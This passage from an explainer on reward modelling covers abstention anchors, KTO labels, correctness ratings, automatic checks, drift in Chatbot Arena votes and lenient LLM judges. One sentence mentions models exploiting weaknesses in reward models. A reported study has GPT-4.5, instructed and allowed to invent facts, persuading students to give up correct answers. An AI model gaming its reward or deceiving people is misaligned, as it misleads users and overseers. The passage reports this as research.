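The researchers turned these labels into pairs by a rule. If the supporting passage was missing, an abstention beat any attempt. If it was present, any attempt beat an abstention, and between two attempts the better supported one won, followed by the correct one and then the complete one. Of 3,600 possible pairs, 1,220 had a winner:

| What decided the pair | Number of pairs |
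|---|---|
| Attempt beat abstention | 610 |
| Abstention beat attempt | 347 |
| Support in the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

Therefore, 957 pairs, or 78%, included an abstention. But the abstention is a reference point for whether the passages allow an answer, not for whether the answer is right. Under the rule, a wrong attempt beats an abstention whenever the supporting passage is present, as if a wrong answer of 41 beat "I am not sure" because the question has an answer. The researchers also dropped ties, which removed pairs of equally good answers along with pairs of equally flawed ones, although the original labels had distinguished the two kinds of tie.

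Abstentions also create a practical problem because they are short. They averaged about 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) in these pairs, compared with about 100 for the attempts they competed with, so length could be mistaken for quality. Ministral-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, ranked 59.3% of the legal pairs in the expected order before training and 61.9% after training on the original legal pairs. This rose to 84.9% when the researchers rewrote answers to make their lengths more similar and added pairs from a general dataset. No legal experts checked the labels, but pairs rebuilt from three other LLM judges' labels had the same preferred answer 91.7% of the time.

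Reward models trained on ordinary preferences can rank abstentions very low. On a general benchmark, Skywork-Reward-8B scored a justified abstention above an unsupported attempt in only 2% of pairs. Ministral-8B did so in 30% of pairs before training and 78% afterward. A system could use the abstention's score as a threshold, showing an answer only if it outscores "I am not sure" on the same prompt. The constant c(x) would cancel because both scores contain it.

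### Pairs that include a verified answer

An answer already known to be correct or faulty can also serve as an anchor. Suppose a judge who puts correctness first compares a new computer program with one that is known to work. If the new program wins, it must work too. If it loses, it may be faulty, or it may work but be harder to read. If the comparison is instead with a program known to be faulty, a loss shows that the new program is faulty too, but a win may mean only that its fault is less serious. When neither program's correctness is known, the result doesn't show whether either one works.

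When we know whether each answer in a pair is correct, the pair contains two correctness labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses such pairs to show a reward model that it should judge correctness. The model is given eight examples in which an accurate solution beats an inaccurate one, and then scores solutions to other mathematics problems. The examples don't include the new problems or their answers, so the model must still find the mistakes itself.

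Training with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on verified pairs still doesn't determine the zero point of the scores, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. To set the zero point, developers have to use what they know about each answer separately, for example by giving all verified answers the same target score.

### Why "chosen" doesn't mean "good"

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on single answers with the labels "desirable" and "undesirable", which might seem to solve the problem. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss for one answer as

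$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(u-z_0))\bigr] & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(u-z_0)) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here u is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, z₀ is a reference point that reflects the average of u over the model's own answers, and the two λs are weights. Training pushes u above z₀ for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones.

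Labels from people who judged each answer separately contain information that pairs lack. But developers who have only pairs can also create labels by marking each winner as desirable and each loser as undesirable. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the KTO loss this way, with one term for the winner of a pair and one for the loser.

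This relabelling adds no information about correctness, because anyone with the original pairs could work out every label. In the multiplication example, the wrong reply 427 with working is labelled desirable, and the right reply 408 without working is labelled undesirable. Training pushes each relabelled answer above or below the reference point z₀ only according to whether it won its comparison, so z₀ is not a threshold for correctness.

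A reply can be labelled "undesirable" without being wrong. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used soothing rewrites of doctors' replies as the preferred answers for KTO and the doctors' original replies as the rejected ones. That may be a sensible way to teach a gentler tone, but the rejected replies could all have been medically correct.

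Even when people judge answers one at a time, the label "desirable" doesn't show which qualities they judged. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the label may reflect any mixture of correctness, helpfulness and other qualities.

### Right-or-wrong labels

A label about correctness has to name correctness as the standard, and somebody or something has to apply it. The main options differ in what they record and what they cost:

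| Judgement | What the label means | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | The judge would accept none of the answers | One more choice per comparison | The judge accepts a wrong answer |
| Right-or-wrong label | The answer meets or fails a named standard | A judge who can check every answer | The judge makes a mistake, or the answer is partly right |
| Correctness rating | How correct the answer is on a scale | A capable judge and agreement on each grade | Nobody has said which grade counts as a pass |
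| Automatic check | The answer matches a known one or passes a test | A known answer or test for every prompt | The program misses an equivalent answer or passes a lucky one |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues built their reward model from yes-or-no labels. They used a language model to extract labels such as "accuracy of information: yes" from human annotators' written comments on pairs of answers. They discarded "partially" labels, which made up 13.8%, and kept only those that matched comments from the other annotators. This cut about 1.2 million labels to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. In a check of 126 labels, a majority of three volunteers agreed with 88.9% of them.

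The reward model reads a prompt, one answer and a named standard, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is

$$\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

which, like the score against rejection, has a fixed zero. The researchers compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same answers, using two benchmarks that mostly test correctness:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
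|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes-or-no labels, standard chosen for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Yes-or-no labels, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% |

Most of the gain on JudgeBench therefore depended on naming a suitable standard for each kind of question. On a third benchmark, which covers seven qualities, the yes-or-no labels did better overall (91.6% against 89.5%), but Bradley-Terry did slightly better on the pairs in which human annotators had marked exactly one answer as accurate (91.5% against 89.4%). So these results don't show that asking about accuracy makes a reward model much better at picking the more accurate of two answers. The fixed zero is the clearer benefit, but all three benchmarks test only the order within pairs, so they can't show whether right answers score above 0 and wrong ones below.

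### Ratings of correctness

Ratings allow partial credit. A judge could score the answer 398 as 2 out of 4 for correctness because the method is right, and score the answer 41 as 0. But a developer would still have to decide whether a 2 passes, and two judges may use the scale differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels partly for this reason.

The HelpSteer2-Preference data let us compare ratings with preferences directly, because annotators rated the answers for correctness, helpfulness and three other qualities and also stated a preference between them. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues scored 92.4% with a reward model trained on all five ratings and 93.0% with one trained on helpfulness alone. Their Bradley-Terry models, trained from scratch on the preferences, scored between 91.5% and 92.7%. The preferences did capture some finer differences, since annotators showed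 a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

Wang and colleagues built their best model by taking a network that predicted helpfulness from 0 to 4 and training it further with Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry training does not require the scores to stay on that scale, so it can improve the ranking but lose the standard that the ratings had supplied.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead train one network to output both a predicted rating for each quality and a Bradley-Terry score, minimising the sum of the two losses. They want to make better use of ratings because human ratings are hard to collect in large numbers and those from LLM judges are often poor. With the same ratings data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained their way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

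In best-of-N tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the jointly trained model also chose better answers than the alternatives did. But they measured quality with another reward model trained on human preferences, so these tests don't show that more answers were correct. Some versions of their method average the predicted ratings, which can hide an error. A wrong answer rated 0 for correctness and 3 for each of four other qualities averages 2.4, the same as a right answer rated 4 for correctness and 2 for each of the others. A threshold for correctness therefore has to be applied to the correctness rating alone.

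### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program scores a response 1 if its final result matches a known answer or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that this removes the subjectivity of human preferences and the need to train a reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that developers adopted such checks partly to stop models from exploiting weaknesses in a reward model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the check is almost free and gives the same result every time, but most open-ended requests have nothing to check against.

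A check also handles a batch of wrong answers better than a preference score does. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to 23 times 19 and all are wrong. The check gives every answer 0. Many training methods then subtract the batch average, so training favours none of the answers, whereas a preference score would favour some wrong answers over others. Training would also favour none of the answers if all 16 were right, but the developer could tell the two batches apart from the original marks.

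Known answers can be expensive to obtain even when the check is easy. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, say the cost is often prohibitive. Some developers use the model's own answers instead, for example by treating its most frequent answer as correct. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) warns that if the model keeps making the same mistake, this method rewards it. Wang, Lu and colleagues obtain known answers for a small number of selected questions and use the model's own for the rest. They report that this made training more stable and improved results on a limited budget.

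Automatic checks also make mistakes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a program that expects "3 hours" and rejects "180 minutes". A program that checks only the final number would also accept 408 from working in which two errors cancelled out. *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains models to check factual claims, guards against lucky guesses by also rewarding the model for finding the right evidence. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a mark of 1 or 0 is too coarse for requests with several requirements, since an answer may meet only some of them.

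### Adding a check to a preference score

Developers often use both kinds of signal, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that recent open models were trained with both human preferences and automatic checks. If a developer combines the two into one score, the method matters. In the earlier drug-dose example, the neat wrong reply scored 2.53 higher than the plain correct one, so adding 1 point for correctness would still leave the wrong reply ahead by 1.53.

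One solution is to squeeze the preference scores into the range from 0 to 0.5 before adding the point. Every correct answer then scores at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them on every prompt. The comparisons still decide which of two correct answers ranks higher. But if the check wrongly rejects "180 minutes", that answer can't score above 0.5, however strongly judges prefer it.

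## How far can absolute verdicts be trusted?

A both-bad vote or a passing grade depends on the judge's standard, which can change. On Chatbot Arena, voters rejected the answers of unchanged models more and more often between 2023 and 2024, although their choices between those models stayed stable for most of that time. People and LLM judges also accept many wrong answers that they cannot check.

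### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena gives voters four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Voters write the prompt themselves and learn the models' names only after voting. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the site's public log to test whether people's standards change. Companies sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the researchers kept only votes between fixed versions, such as gpt-4-0314 or models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

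They describe a vote with a threshold. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and let r be the quality an answer needs before the voter accepts it. The voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_A,q_B)<r$$

and otherwise, ties aside, picks the better one. The threshold r does the same job as the value of rejection in the outside-option model. With the models fixed, both-bad votes can become more common because r rises, because voters notice more flaws, or because something else makes the answers worse, such as harder prompts.

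The researchers compared each pair of models only with itself at other times. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Outcome | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer better | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

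Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of both-bad votes rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Under the outside-option formula, if the answers did not change, a rise of that size means the value of rejection went up by about 0.5. If 62% of judges would have accepted an answer on its own in the first period, only 50% would accept it in the second.

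The evidence that the comparisons were steady comes mostly from 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. Over the 2024 data, both-bad votes became about 14 points more common, whereas the stronger model won decisive votes about as often as before, give or take 1.9 points at 95% confidence. The comparisons were less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months and later recovered only about half of that. Those early months had few votes on a small set of models.

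The site's overall both-bad rate did not fall between May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%), even though the comparisons imply that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. That score counts ties and both-bad votes as half a win for each side.

### Prompts, interface and voters

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways to see whether something other than the voters had changed. These are some of the results:

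| Votes or method | Rise in both-bad votes per month (points) |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for prompt language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept about the same length | 1.16 |
| Trend between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Same voter identifier, over at least a month | 1.90 |
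| Same identifier and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Answer length matters because a company can give a fixed model new instructions or limits, which would often change how much the model writes. The voting page also changed 56 times, and the rise persisted between those changes.

A change in prompts is harder to rule out as the cause of the rise. The log contains no text, only labels for things like language and difficulty. All the measured features of the prompt and conversation together explain about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. On prompts that many people sent, the rise was 1.61 points a month with a standard error of 0.96, so it could be zero. People may have begun to ask harder questions in ways the labels miss.

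A change in who votes can't easily explain a rise within the same voter. However, the voter identifiers come from network addresses, which an office or household can share, so some comparisons of a voter with "themselves" involve different people. One person can also vote from several addresses. The strictest version of the comparison covers 1,292 identifiers that were each used to judge the same pair twice.

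Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so practice on the site can't be the whole explanation. Voters didn't become harsher right after seeing a strong model, either. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards slowly follow general AI progress. But the average quality of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew over the same months would fit the data equally well. The data also cover only Arena voters, who like comparing chatbots, and end in August 2024.

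The most important limitation for correctness is that the votes can't show whether voters raised their threshold or looked more closely. Later verdicts are nearer the truth if voters learned to spot invented facts, but merely stricter about layout if they came to expect tidier layouts.

### A zero point that moves

Under the outside-option model, choices between answers would drift less than absolute verdicts because a change in the value of rejection shifts every answer's score equally. This moves the zero point that determines whether a judge accepts an answer, but it doesn't affect which of two answers the judge prefers. Comparisons therefore give a steadier ranking, though one without a zero point.

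Developers who pool labels from different years may mix different standards. Suppose a developer trains a model on answers that people marked acceptable or unacceptable, some in 2023 and some in 2024. The same answer could be acceptable in the first batch and unacceptable in the second, and a threshold fitted to both would match neither year's standard. Pairwise comparisons from the two years would conflict less.

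Chen and colleagues tested a way to correct a model's both-bad rate using fixed models as a reference. They estimated how far the rate had risen each month on pairs that did not include the model being corrected, and subtracted that rise from the model's rate. If a model's rate goes from 15% to 23% while the rate on the reference pairs rises by 7 points, the corrected rate is 16%. Without the correction, 17 of 18 frequently judged models seemed to get significantly worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, although three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

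The correction removes whatever the pairs have in common, including any general shift towards harder prompts, so its success doesn't show that voters caused the drift. It also keeps the old standard without improving it, so a wrong answer that voters accepted in May 2023 still counts as acceptable after the correction.

Chen and colleagues recommend that every future comparison collect both a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability. Saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference than fixed models, because those models still receive new prompts. They also advise against removing all drift, because people's needs may really have grown. A platform can report one figure by the old standard and another by the current one.

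### How often people accept wrong answers

A judge's threshold could stay perfectly still and still let errors through. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw some form of explanation:

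| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers nearly as often as correct ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell the two apart. Their figures are less clear-cut, because people shown the raw reasoning had the same overall accuracy as those shown the arguments, 60.4%. Each condition had 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points between conditions could easily be due to chance.

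A convincing conversation can do more. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two options. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a given answer and permission to make things up. In the first four conversations it argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer in that last conversation:

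| Last question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the assistant less persuasive (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). In the lower two rows, every student who changed their answer gave up a correct one. Of these confident students, 17% changed their answer after only a one-line hint from the assistant, compared with 42% after a conversation.

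Students noticed some falsehoods. In the first conversation, which was always about a question they felt sure of, the assistant persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure of, it was no more persuasive when it was right. These were psychology students talking to an assistant instructed to persuade them, so the rates won't carry over to ordinary annotation. But an annotator who never learns the right answers is in much the same position as the students who got no feedback.

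Adding an "I don't know" option helps only if people use it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to mostly wrong AI advice used that option less, instead giving answers that were more often incorrect, and they reported more confidence. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the advice but got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more often, which partly corrected the problem.

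### LLM judges that pass too many answers

LLM judges tend to be lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hid this because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

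In the notation used earlier, a grader passes right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. A system with accuracy *a* then has a pass rate of

$$p=ta+f(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

With *t* at 0.96 and *f* at 0.75, a system that is right 30% of the time passes 81% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time passes 94%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting pass rates with the judge's error rates. Someone first has to measure those rates on answers whose correctness is known, and small measurement errors can distort the corrected result when *t* and *f* are close. If *f* is really 0.75 but the developer estimates it at 0.70, the corrected figure for the first system is 43% instead of 30%.

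Jain and colleagues estimated the judges' error rates from human labels for five models' feedback, which reduced the largest error in estimated accuracy to 1.2 percentage points. Their method assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every system. Gemma's grading on SimpleQA would have violated that assumption, because Gemma caught far more of the weak systems' mistakes than of the strong systems'.

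Newer judges show the same leniency on harder material. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the marks that 48 experts and seven LLM judges gave to AI-written proofs for 272 university mathematics problems. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average marks were up to 0.36 too high, and Claude Opus 4.5's were up to 0.18 too high. Because leniency differs between judges, replacing one with another can move the effective threshold as much as months of drift among human voters.

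### Errors that the judge does not see

Switching from grades to comparisons doesn't help a judge who can't see the mistake. Suppose a judge overlooks the slip in the working behind 398. When grading, the judge passes 398 just as readily as 408, so *t* equals *f*. If the judge compares the two answers instead and their working is equally neat, the judge can only guess, and the chance *q* of picking the right one is a half. Collecting many more judgements of either kind would not show which of two systems is more accurate. Comparison does have the small advantage that two different products can't both be right, so seeing them side by side may prompt the judge to do the multiplication.

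Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested both formats on search results. Four small open models judged how relevant passages were to a query, which is a different standard from correctness. When the models graded passages as relevant or not, they rated 19% to 45% of them too high and only 2% to 11% too low. When they compared two passages of unequal relevance, they picked the less relevant one in both orders only 4% to 10% of the time, but in 24% to 45% of pairs they changed their choice when the passages swapped places. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so filtering verdicts by confidence would have caught few errors.

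A reference solution can make up for some of what a judge can't do. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that, with a reference solution, the best cheap judges agreed with pass-or-fail grades about as well as leading models that cost ten to a hundred times more. An earlier study of a similar question had found cheap judges about 10% less accurate. The paper's explanation is that a judge with a reference has less to work out for itself.

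The judge still has to apply the reference correctly. In *RealMath-Eval*, by Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), four leading models marked 224 real high-school exam answers with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Depending on the model, 26% to 49% of the marks were at least two points away from the expert's. A second human marker was never that far off on a sample of 50. Mao and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors. The most common kind, with 26 cases, was misjudging how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there.

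When a program can check a response against a known answer, the verdict doesn't depend on a judge's standard, so it doesn't drift. The program would have marked 437 as the correct product of 23 and 19 in both May 2023 and August 2024, however strict voters had become. For a legal argument or medical advice, there may be no agreed answer to check against, and then someone has to use their judgement to set the threshold.
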